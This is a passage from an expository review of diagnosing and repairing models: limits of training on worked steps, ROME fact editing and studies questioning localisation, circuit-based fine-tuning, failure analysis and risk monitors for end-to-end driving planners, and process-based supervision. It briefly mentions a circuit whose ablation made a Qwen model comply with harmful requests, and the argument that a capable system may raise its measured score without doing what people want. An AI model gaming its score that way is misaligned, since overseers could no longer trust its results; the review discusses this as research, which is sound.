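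Written steps cannot increase the number of examples that the best possible learner needs, because that learner can ignore them, but a model trained in practice may not ignore them. *CoT Information* (2025) points out that training on written steps penalises errors in the steps, whereas the test counts only errors in the answer. Some of the training may therefore go towards reproducing steps that the answer does not require.

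Learning each step fairly well may also not be enough when the steps involve chance, as when a language model samples its next token. "Stochastic Autoregressive Learning" shows that small errors in the probabilities can build up over a long chain. Learning each step of a T-step chain T times more accurately always guarantees a given accuracy for the final answer, and for some sets of rules this extra accuracy is essentially unavoidable.

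### Steps that are correct but inconsistent

Training on steps can fail even if every step is correct. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) studied worked solutions from several sources that reach the same answers by different steps. One source might multiply column by column, while another adds whole partial products such as 48 and 360. Each source's solutions are easy to learn from separately.

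Joshi and colleagues proved that learning can become computationally hard with only two sources, if each covers different problems and it is hard to tell from a problem which source would have solved it. This is true even if every training example names its source. A small set of solutions from a single source can make learning easy again, as can asking chosen sources to solve chosen problems. An engineer who wants to supply a missing step therefore needs to describe it the same way throughout the training data.

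Training on longer worked solutions may not improve a model steadily. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) shows that when the context is short, training on solutions with more steps can at first make a model worse at problems that need many steps, before it learns to reason correctly.

The amount of labelling may be easier to reduce. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that updates its state with each new input, such as a running total on a 12-hour clock. The usual approach is to label the state after every step. The paper's algorithm instead breaks long problems into short ones, learns those first, and combines what it has learned, requesting the correct state only at steps it selects. The number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of the number of steps.

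This works because the state contains everything that later steps need from earlier ones, so any stretch of the calculation is a complete problem. Transformers don't have to work this way, because they can attend to all the earlier text. The algorithm also needs a source that can give the correct state at any requested point, and no such source exists for most of a language model's internal steps.

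## Why editing at the diagnosed location often fails

The repairs to multiplication all produced new models. An engineer already using a large model would rather change only the faulty part, as with a bad stage in a pipeline. The natural approach is to find where in the model a behaviour arises, which researchers call localisation, and change the weights there. This assumes that the place where a method detects a behaviour is also the best place to change it. Tests have mostly contradicted that assumption, although a few diagnoses have led to better repairs.

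### Rewriting one fact with ROME

The standard example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME rewrites a single fact, for instance by making a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

The researchers chose the location by causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts the subject's name with noise. They traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the MLPs' output in the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the attention output at that token raised it by only 1.6 points. They inferred that these MLPs work like a memory that takes in the subject and outputs facts about it.

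An MLP has two weight matrices. The first helps to turn the residual stream into a vector k, the key. The second, W, turns the key into the MLP's output Wk, the value. ROME changes only W, in one layer:

1. Find the key. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and average the keys at the name's last token. Call the result k\*.
2. Find a new value. Search for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
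3. Insert the pair. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while the outputs for other keys move as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so it moves outputs only along one direction, Λ. For any other key k, the output moves by Λ times k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which measures how much the two keys overlap. In the simplest case, where C has no effect and every key has length 1, a key with a similarity of 0.1 to the Space Needle's key gets a tenth of the change.

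Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 2,000 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, first for the original wording and then for rephrasings. The last column shows how often the old answer was still more probable for similar subjects, for which it was correct.

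| Method | New answer, original wording | New answer, rephrased | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME was the only one of these methods whose edits carried over to new wordings while leaving most similar facts intact. The researchers also tried editing GPT-2 XL at each layer. On average, the edits generalised best in the middle layers that causal tracing had highlighted, which seemed to confirm that the diagnosis had shown where to edit.

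### Tracing a fact does not show which layer to edit

That agreement disappeared when Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. If p is the probability of the new answer, the success of an edit was

success = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

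An edit that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would score 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

Causal tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method, MEMIT, normally edit. ROME still scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13 between the tracing result and edit success).

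Edits that nearly always succeed leave little variation for tracing to explain, but Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, with other goals such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task in which the model had to give the right answer from a noisy input like the one used in causal tracing.

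These results refute the idea that an engineer should edit a fact in the layer where causal tracing finds it, but they do not show that causal tracing is wrong about where the model carries information. Tracing also helped identify the last token of the subject's name as a good position for edits, and that finding stands. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers add to the residual stream, so many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. They tested short English prompts about simple facts on models with at most six billion parameters, and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

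People can use ROME without tracing anything. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in language models, applied ROME at a software toolkit's default layer.

### Why a successful edit proves little

Researchers often edit the part of a model they suspect, see the behaviour change as expected, and conclude that they had found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to pick the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to each head's output to make the model more truthful.

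With those fixed vectors, editing the 16 located heads worked far better than editing random sets of 16. But the method had used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors, so edits at other heads may have failed only because their vectors were poor. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits at the located heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but edits at random heads often did too. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had scored well on the probes.

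These edits were less local than they sound, because each one wrote its change through the chosen head but set the strength of that change from the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information from the other heads, which may help explain why so many heads worked. The original reasoning still fails, because the edit succeeded whether or not the chosen head held the information.

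The located heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they may be connected to what the model can recognise as true, even if they have no special control over what it writes. The study covers only one behaviour in one model, but it shows that a successful edit is weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made, because an edit can also work by disrupting something the behaviour depends on.

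### How local repairs go wrong

The simplest problem is that the same weights serve many facts and tasks, so a change for one purpose affects others. When a single layer of GPT-J was fine-tuned to insert one fact, the model gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects. Side effects may even reach tasks that seem unrelated, because a model can use the same feature for both. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used one feature both for addition and for dating journal volumes.

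The rest of the network can also compensate for a change. When researchers disable one part of a model, later parts sometimes make up for the loss, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. The parallel routes that Yavuz found in small models suggest that models often have the spare capacity to do this. Simply removing a faulty part doesn't account for this effect, but ROME partly does, because it runs the remaining layers while it searches for v\*.

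A located part may also depend on the parts around it. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that makes a small Qwen model refuse harmful requests. Under activation patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. The circuit contained 256 of the 364 components, but when the researchers set the others to zero, the model preferred to comply with the harmful requests.

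An edit can change a model's answer while apparently leaving much of the underlying knowledge in place. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three models with seven to nine billion parameters to change the sport they named for certain athletes. After they trained only the components that causal tracing had ranked highest, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, which restored up to 63% of the true answers for the other half.

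Editing a fact often leaves the facts that follow from it unchanged. Meng and colleagues note that ROME works in only one direction, so editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Balesni and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary fine-tuning when their attempts to make models combine newly learned facts failed. A model that has learned who someone's new spouse is may therefore be unable to say where that person's spouse was born.

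Many small edits can add up to serious damage. After a series of ROME edits to the same layer, the output for an unrelated key k has moved by

Σ Λᵢ (kᵢᵀC⁻¹k)

where i runs over the edits, if one ignores how each edit alters the next. A hundred equal disturbances in random directions add up to about ten times the size of one, and a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times. Even a single edit lowered GPT-J's score on similar subjects from 83.0% to 78.9%, and Meng and colleagues did not intend ROME for large numbers of facts.

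Repeated edits don't always add up to large harm, however. Guo and colleagues changed 64 facts in four rounds of 16, and the results were slightly more robust than when they changed all 64 at once. In every round, they also trained the model to keep other facts and to predict ordinary text. Without such protection, ordinary fine-tuning can quickly do general harm. When Seth and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on 500 yes-or-no questions, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.05 to between 14.2 and 22.0.

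### Circuits that move during training

Fine-tuning only the located components should in theory limit the damage and still let the model learn. A fair test must compare this with fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen components, because training fewer weights may help by itself.

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions. Training only the 800 components that a circuit search had picked worked better than training everything, but not noticeably better than training 800 random ones.

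The researchers think this happens because a model comes to rely on different components as it learns, so freezing everything outside the original circuit may freeze parts the model would have needed. The circuit shifted even on a gender task that Mistral-7B could already do with more than 85% accuracy. The important attention components changed much more than the MLPs, so a diagnosis made before training should be more useful for stored knowledge than for skills. The researchers found only weak support for this when they trained the model to forget biology facts. Its error rate on those facts was 73.6% with located components and 71.6% with random ones, a gap of just two points. For a copying skill that depends on attention, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%.

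Seth and colleagues also found no benefit from choosing the components in a circuit. They trained 30% of the weights on the yes-or-no questions, selecting them either by various methods or at random. Over 16 combinations of model and selection method, accuracy averaged 0.001 lower with the chosen weights than with random ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Freezing the rest of the model kept perplexity on Wikipedia text at about 12 to 14, well below most of the figures for full training, whether the trained weights were chosen or random.

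The same study suggests that a ranking of components that better explains a model's behavior can even be a worse guide to which components to remove. It compared ten rankings for deciding which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B to remove. The rankings whose circuits did best under activation patching tended to preserve the least accuracy (a correlation of −0.78), though this was for one model and one task.

### Diagnoses that led to better repairs

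Guo and colleagues provide perhaps the best evidence that location can matter. They distinguished two steps in how a model recalls an athlete's sport. Early MLPs look up the sport and add it to the residual stream, and later parts of the model extract it to produce the answer. To find the lookup step, they trained probes to read the sport at every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers.

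This worked much better than training the parts that causal tracing had picked. Retraining on half the athletes recovered only about 20% of the old answers for the rest, compared with up to 63%. When the researchers asked about the edited athletes in a multiple-choice format, the model gave the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than with any other selection method, including training random MLPs or all of them. The advantage nearly vanished on an easier task, in which the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in a group, such as all basketball players, to another sport, such as golf.

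This result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether a model gave the new answer. An edit in almost any layer can achieve that. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer was gone, and that depended on whether they had changed the step that supplies the fact or a later step that reports it.

If circuits move, another remedy is to predict where they will go. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), three members of the team that had found the movement, tried this in *Beyond Static Interpretability*. They trained a model very briefly, on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, and measured how each part's importance changed. They then extended the trend:

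later importance ≈ present importance + average rate of change × expected distance

The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on arithmetic after full training. The first results column is for training only the top 20% of individual weights. The second is for LoRA, which trains a small addition to each matrix; here, the more important matrices got larger additions. The first row shows training without selection.

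| Basis for choosing | Individual weights | Whole matrices |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 43.8% | 76.4% |
| Importance before training | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| Importance after brief training | 87.2% | 99.6% |
| Predicted later importance | 98.8% | 100% |

The score of 15.7% for training every weight is very low for sums of two to five digits, so the settings probably did not suit that method. Random selection is a more informative comparison, and the prediction clearly beats it. Importance before training also beats random selection here, unlike in the team's earlier study. The size of the selection may partly explain the difference, since the earlier study also found an advantage over random selection once it used larger circuits. On language-understanding tasks, the methods scored within a few points of each other. All these tasks had very short answers, often a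 single token, and the researchers acknowledge that the approach does not yet extend to long ones.

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) worked with longer answers in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, which aims to correct faulty reasoning in maths problems. Their method looks for the exact word where a solution goes wrong:

1. Generate a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.
2. Feed the model longer and longer openings of one solution until adding a single token changes whether it reaches the right answer. In one problem about absent pupils, the model had written "6 girls were absent, but". Continuing with "the" led to the right answer, and continuing with "no" led to a wrong one.
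3. Find the attention heads and neurons that favour the right token when their output is doubled.
4. Train only those parts to prefer the right token.

The next table compares this method with the same training applied to all components and with ordinary LoRA training on complete solutions. The scores are for problems generated from the same templates as the training problems.

| Model | Original | Located parts only | All parts | LoRA |
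|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

The method beat LoRA on two of the four models while changing less than 2% of the components. But training all the components on the same tokens worked about as well and generally did no more harm to the models' other abilities. Finding the right token in the written solution mattered more than finding the right components in the network. Every model improved less when the researchers instead used the first token at which the two solutions differed.

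*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) reports that training only the layers picked by a form of activation patching beat training all layers on 11 reasoning tasks, with 70% fewer trained parameters. The results of Seth and colleagues suggest that some of that gain may come from training fewer layers rather than the right ones.

An engineer can also train the model to make a circuit smaller, rather than search for the circuit in the unchanged model. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) does this by repeatedly cutting weak connections and retraining the model to behave as before using those that remain. On completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, this reduced the circuit to 24 attention heads, compared with 61 in a matched circuit from the unchanged model. Across four behaviours and eight models, its circuits were smaller than those from the best existing method in 30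 of 32 cases. A smaller circuit is easier to check, though it may still share weights with other tasks.

In the more convincing repairs, the researchers knew the right result (an athlete's sport, for example, or the next word of a solution) at the point they wanted to change, and they trained the model on that result. The tasks were also narrow enough to check the answers automatically. The successful repairs to two-fact questions and multiplication met the same conditions. These conditions are much harder to meet for a behaviour such as honesty in open conversation, where nobody can say what a particular layer should compute.

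## Diagnosis and correction in end-to-end driving models

If a car with a staged driving system brakes on an empty road, an engineer can check which objects the perception stage reported, what movement the prediction stage forecast for them, and which path the planning stage chose. A fully end-to-end model turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) note in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this makes it hard to find where an error began.

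As a compromise, many researchers now train a model as a whole but divide it into named parts with readable outputs. These outputs can show that the model failed to detect a bus, but they are less reliable for explaining why it chose a particular path.

The evidence also depends on the kind of test. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recording, and researchers compare its planned path with the path the human driver took. The plan has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the model drives the car, so a small error can take it into situations the recordings never covered.

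### UniAD and its readable parts

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced the best-known compromise, UniAD. It combines the images from six cameras into a view from above and has five main parts:

- The tracking part finds other road users and follows them over time.
- The mapping part finds lanes, dividers and crossings.
- The motion part predicts several possible paths for each road user.
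- The occupancy part predicts which patches of ground will be taken.
- The planner proposes a path for the car.

Hu and colleagues first trained the tracking and mapping parts, then trained everything together. The parts before the planner also learned from labelled examples of their own tasks, a form of intermediate supervision. To find out whether these parts helped, the researchers trained several versions and tested them on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The table shows the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and how often the planned path would have led to a collision.

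| Version | Distance from human path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Planner with tracking, mapping and motion | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five parts | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All five tasks as separate outputs of a shared network | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

The last version had readable outputs for every task but did worse than the planner alone. The gain therefore came from connecting the parts so that the planner could use the earlier results.

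### Whether the outputs show what the planner used

UniAD's parts pass each other vectors, called queries, rather than boxes or maps. Each query may represent one road user or one piece of road. The model produces the readable box from the vector, but the next part receives the vector itself, which may contain more than the box. The planner also uses the view from above directly. Hu and colleagues mention a case in which the planned path stayed reasonable even though the tracking part had missed some objects. This is good for safety, but it means the list of detected objects is an incomplete record of what the plan depended on. Passing vectors also rules out simple stage substitution, because an engineer who adds a missing box still doesn't have the vector that the next part needs.

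In other cases, the readable outputs are right but the plan does not reflect them. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) tested UniAD and a related planner, VAD, in photorealistic closed-loop simulations of dangerous situations. UniAD's planner often produced hazardous paths even though its perception was good. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example in which UniAD detected a road user approaching from the side but still planned to drive straight on.

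UniAD has an extra step that can correct such plans. After the planner proposes a path, an optimiser moves it away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied, while keeping it as close as possible to the original. When *NeuroNCAP* applied this step to VAD, the collision rate fell from 92.5% to 50.7%. The model's perception and prediction therefore contained information that could have prevented many collisions, but the planner had used it poorly. The correction also sometimes did harm. In one case it pushed the path the wrong way, and the car steered into the other road user and accelerated just before impact.

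Open-loop tests can hide this problem. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested a small network that received information such as the car's own speed and acceleration but no camera images. It did about as well as UniAD and VAD on the usual open-loop measures, probably because the best guess is often that the car will carry on as before for the next three seconds. The differences between versions of UniAD in the table are therefore weak evidence that the planner relies on perception in the way its design suggests.

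Removing whole parts of a driving model gives mixed results. *MAP* (2025) reports that switching off the outputs of the perception modules in an existing planner made little difference, perhaps because the planner did not use them effectively. These outputs would be wasted steps by the definition used for language models. But when the same researchers built a simpler planner without tracking, motion prediction or occupancy, it did relatively badly on collisions.

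*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) removed parts of UniAD in closed-loop tests. Removing the motion part made the driving clearly worse, but removing the occupancy part improved it. According to the paper, the occupancy part slowed the whole system's responses at critical moments, and its better predictions did not make up for the delay. In the open-loop comparison by Hu and colleagues, the same part had reduced collisions the most. Open-loop tests use recorded driving, which does not change when a model responds slowly, so they can miss a result that is correct but too late to be useful.

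### Removing one road user at a time

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, measured more directly what a planner relies on. The researchers, who work at the Chinese carmaker Geely, studied SparseDrive, a published planner that also represents each road user by a vector. They ran it on 81 frames from nuScenes and tested each detected road user in turn:

1. Set the road user's vector to zero, run the planning part again, and measure how far the planned path moves.
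2. Estimate from the road user's position, speed and type whether it could physically affect the car, for example because it is in the car's lane.
3. Flag it if it has a large effect on the plan but could not physically matter.

The third step is important because a large effect can be appropriate, as when a planner reacts strongly to a car braking just ahead. In a simulation with shortcuts the researchers had planted, such as braking for mailboxes, 95% of the objects the method flagged were real shortcuts, compared with 34% when they flagged objects by the size of the effect alone.

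In SparseDrive, relevant road users had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the planned path about as much as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046, as a share of the original plan). This comparison somewhat overstates the problem because it sets the largest of dozens of effects against an average. An engineer could still use it to find particular frames and objects to examine.

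The researchers then removed the flagged road users from the planner's input without retraining it. The average distance from the human driver's path rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that open-loop distance cannot measure this kind of improvement. They may be right, but the figures are equally consistent with a correction that did not help, and only a closed-loop test could show whether it did.

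### Tracing features to driving scores

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied two planners, iPad and GTRS, that score many candidate paths and choose the best. iPad concentrates on one overall score for each path. GTRS has separate outputs, called scoring heads, for progress, avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and other requirements. The researchers proceeded as follows:

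1. They chose the vector that each planner computes for a candidate path just before scoring it, because the scores depend on what this vector contains.
2. They trained sparse autoencoders on these vectors and left the planners themselves unchanged. For GTRS they selected one with 256 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. It reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the vectors. Larger ones tended to scatter information about the car's own motion over many features, and the researchers worried that they would memorise particular scenes.
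3. They labelled features by looking at the scenes that activated them most, grouping features that were active together, and tracing them back to regions of the camera images. They also removed inputs to see which features changed.
4. They estimated each feature's effect on every scoring head, and checked the strongest candidates by activation patching.
5. They set harmful features to zero and measured whether the planner then chose better paths.

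Removing the rear camera from iPad did not change the activity of any feature and had no measurable effect on the planner's score. The researchers suggest that developers could either leave the camera out or find a way to make the model use it during training, and that other models trained on the same data may have the same gap. A planner apparently loses little in those recordings by ignoring what is behind it, but a car changing lanes on a real road needs that information.

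In GTRS, several features were active when another car was driving ahead, and they influenced all the scoring heads. Much of this makes sense, since a car ahead limits how far the vehicle can go. The features had a much stronger effect on the collision heads, as they should, for candidate paths that would probably have hit the car ahead.

But one of them, feature 58, also influenced the traffic-light head. A car close ahead often means there is a junction or a red light, so the model seems to have learned to use the car ahead as a sign of a red light. This shortcut could fail when the self-driving car reaches a red light with no car in front of it. A test on such scenes would show how much the planner depends on the shortcut.

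### What suppressing features achieved

Motzkus and Bernhard suppressed features 177, 59 and 71, but not feature 58. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely related to it. They chose these features for their effect on the scores rather than for any driving situation the features represented. The table shows the results on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, where 1 is the best possible score.

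| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without an autoencoder, had an overall score of 0.524. Inserting the autoencoder lowered this to 0.496 because it copied the vector imperfectly. About 0.03 of the improvement therefore only recovered this loss, and the gain over the original planner was about 0.07.

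Some of the remaining gain may have little to do with the diagnosis. One of the larger autoencoders scored 0.552 with nothing suppressed, better than the original planner, so an imperfect copy of the vector can evidently improve the choice of path by itself. Suppressing three random features would be a useful comparison, as random components are in studies of language models, but the paper does not report one.

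The planner also became more cautious. It stayed on the road and avoided collisions more often, but made less progress. That may well be a good trade-off, though a developer could also get it by giving progress less weight in the overall score. In NAVSIM, the other road users follow the recording whatever the car does, so it is not a full closed-loop test and would not show any trouble a more hesitant car might cause for drivers behind it.

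The traffic-light shortcut has a clear and plausible explanation, but nobody repaired it, and the traffic-light score was already 0.999, so the benchmark could have shown almost no improvement. Suppressing feature 177 and its two relatives did improve the driving score, but the researchers did not establish what had been wrong.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that such features influence driving. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a simpler planner with one camera. Turning individual features up or down changed the planner's braking and the curve of its path in predictable ways. They also trained a small add-on network that used the features to help select a path. It reduced selection errors by 3.44%, more than the same add-on achieved without the features. This is a general improvement rather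 than the repair of a known fault.

### Predicting errors from what the planner relies on

A warning system only has to detect that a failure is likely, not explain or correct it. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a planner is more likely to make mistakes when its plan depends on a small part of what the cameras show.

They divided the images from all six cameras into regions and searched for the set S that best accounted for the planned path. Let y be the original path, y(S) the path when the planner receives only those regions, and y(without S) the path when it receives everything else. The search looks for a high value of

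F(S) = −a × ‖y(S) − y‖ + b × ‖y(without S) − y‖

where a and b are fixed weights. A good set reproduces the path by itself, and removing it changes the path a great deal. The search adds regions one group at a time, and each region's contribution to F becomes its importance.

The researchers then calculated three statistics from the resulting map: how concentrated the importance is across all the images, how spread out it is within each camera's image, and how unequally it is divided among the cameras. They combined the three to predict errors by UniAD and two other planners, BridgeAD and GenAD, on nuScenes.

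The combined statistics had a correlation of about 0.30 with the distance between the planned and human paths. They also gave a randomly chosen plan with a collision a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The result held on scenes the researchers had not used to fit the prediction. The number and arrangement of objects in the scene predicted collisions much less well, at 55% to 64% on the same measure, so the statistics were not simply identifying crowded streets.

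A correlation of 0.30 is too weak for judging individual plans. When the researchers flagged the tenth of plans with the highest predicted error, about 40% of them were among the actual worst tenth. That is four times the rate expected by chance, but most of the flagged plans were still false alarms. The method is also far too slow to use in a moving car, since analysing one moment took about three minutes for GenAD and 21 minutes for UniAD. All the tests were open-loop.

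The importance map is only a partial explanation. It shows which parts of the images a plan depended on, but not what the planner computed from them or why the result was wrong. The study did not include any attempt to correct plans.

### Anticipating failures from internal vectors

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, read the planner's internal vectors instead, which is fast enough to do while the car is driving. Their monitor uses linear probes, with separate weights for other road users, the car itself and the map, to give each vector a risk value r. It then combines all the values into one warning score:

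g = log [ (1/N) × Σ exp(r) ]

where N is the number of vectors. This is an average that gives extra weight to high values, so that one dangerous car still counts when there are 50 harmless ones.

In closed-loop tests, three planners, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, drove the same simulated routes, and the monitor had to predict whether a serious failure would occur within two seconds. These failures included collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and leaving the route. The researchers compared the monitor with a simpler one that reads no internal vectors and measures only how much the planner's recent plans and controls have changed.

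The table shows how well each monitor ranked moments by risk, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, and the average length of its warnings, counting missed failures as zero seconds. The researchers set the alarm thresholds on the test routes themselves so that at most 5% of safe moments caused a false alarm.

| Planner | Ranking, internal monitor | Ranking, simpler monitor | Warning, internal monitor | Warning, simpler monitor |
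|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 0.70 s | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 1.12 s | 0.77 s |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 1.23 s | 1.16 s |

In real use, engineers have to set the threshold in advance. When Liang and colleagues did this, their monitor still gave earlier warnings and caught more failures for UniAD and VAD. For DriveTransformer, however, the simpler monitor caught 60% of failures and theirs caught 44%. Internal vectors contain useful signs of danger, but watching whether the planner keeps changing its plan may sometimes be enough.

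Even a good monitor of this kind would be hard to use by itself. A 5% false-alarm rate means about three minutes of warnings in every hour of safe driving. A monitor that reads a planner's vectors also depends on the planner's perception. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a similar monitor failed to predict a collision with a bus because UniAD had not detected the bus, so the vectors contained no information about it.

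Liang and colleagues can also calculate separate risk scores for other road users, the car itself and the map, but they say these scores are not causal explanations. For DriveTransformer, a monitor that used only the car's own vectors gave warnings about as early as the full version did. Those vectors may reflect an unsafe plan without showing which mistake led to it. The method predicts failures but does not explain or correct them.

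### From a failure to new training data

Commercial developers have to correct faults as well as predict them. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most of the industry still used a separate model for each task. Some companies have since moved towards single models, and Yang and colleagues give version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving as an example. Motzkus (of the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO) and Bernhard say developers usually debug an end-to-end model by repeatedly choosing new data and retraining, "guided mainly by best guesses".

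*CorrectAD* (2025) automates some of the guessing about what caused a failure. After a collision, an AI model receives video from six viewpoints and the planned path. It classifies the cause as foreground, background or weather, then names the specific factor. It is instructed to simulate the planner's decision-making but has no access to the planner's internal activity, so its answer, such as a truck in heavy rain, is a hypothesis about the scene.

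Such an answer can help developers decide which examples to add, but it doesn't identify the internal fault. If a car hits a truck in the rain, the model may have failed to detect the truck, or may have detected it and planned badly. More pictures of trucks in the rain would address the first fault, while the second calls for examples of how to drive around a truck. The readable outputs of a model such as UniAD could at least help an engineer tell which fault occurred.

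## Designs that keep the steps visible, and what they cost

Engineers can avoid some of this diagnosis by building or training a model so that its steps have known roles, as UniAD partly does. They can also make the answer depend on quantities that people have named, train a network to follow a human-written program, or remove most of a network's connections so that the rest are easier to trace. A language model can also write out its steps in words. To varying degrees, these approaches reduce accuracy or require more labelling or computing power, and further training can change what a visible step means.

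### Supervising steps instead of results

Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought in 2022, made the general case for process-based systems, in which people understand how the task divides into steps and supervise those steps directly. An outcome-based system learns from final results. To answer questions from the web, for example, a developer could train one network to go straight from question to answer, or train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarise them, each from human demonstrations. A mixed system keeps those stages but trains the query-writing network to produce whatever queries lead to highly rated answers.

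One reason to prefer supervising the process is that some tasks provide no usable results to learn from. For example, training a model on the outcomes of 30-year forecasts would require waiting 30 years. Another reason is that a capable system may learn to raise its measured score without doing what people want. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare a process-based system to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

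The argument depends on finding steps that make sense separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun sketch a process for deciding whether to take iron supplements, which involves searching for studies, discarding those that are irrelevant, badly designed or likely to be biased, and combining the rest. They admit that this is "far from a great process". They also point out that every neural network is outcome-based to some extent, because training chooses its weights according to how well the whole network does. Splitting a task into stages therefore still leaves opaque parts, though smaller ones. They warn that tuning for a final score erodes the meaning of those parts, which is easier to test when each part has a name and a correct value.

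### Concept bottleneck models

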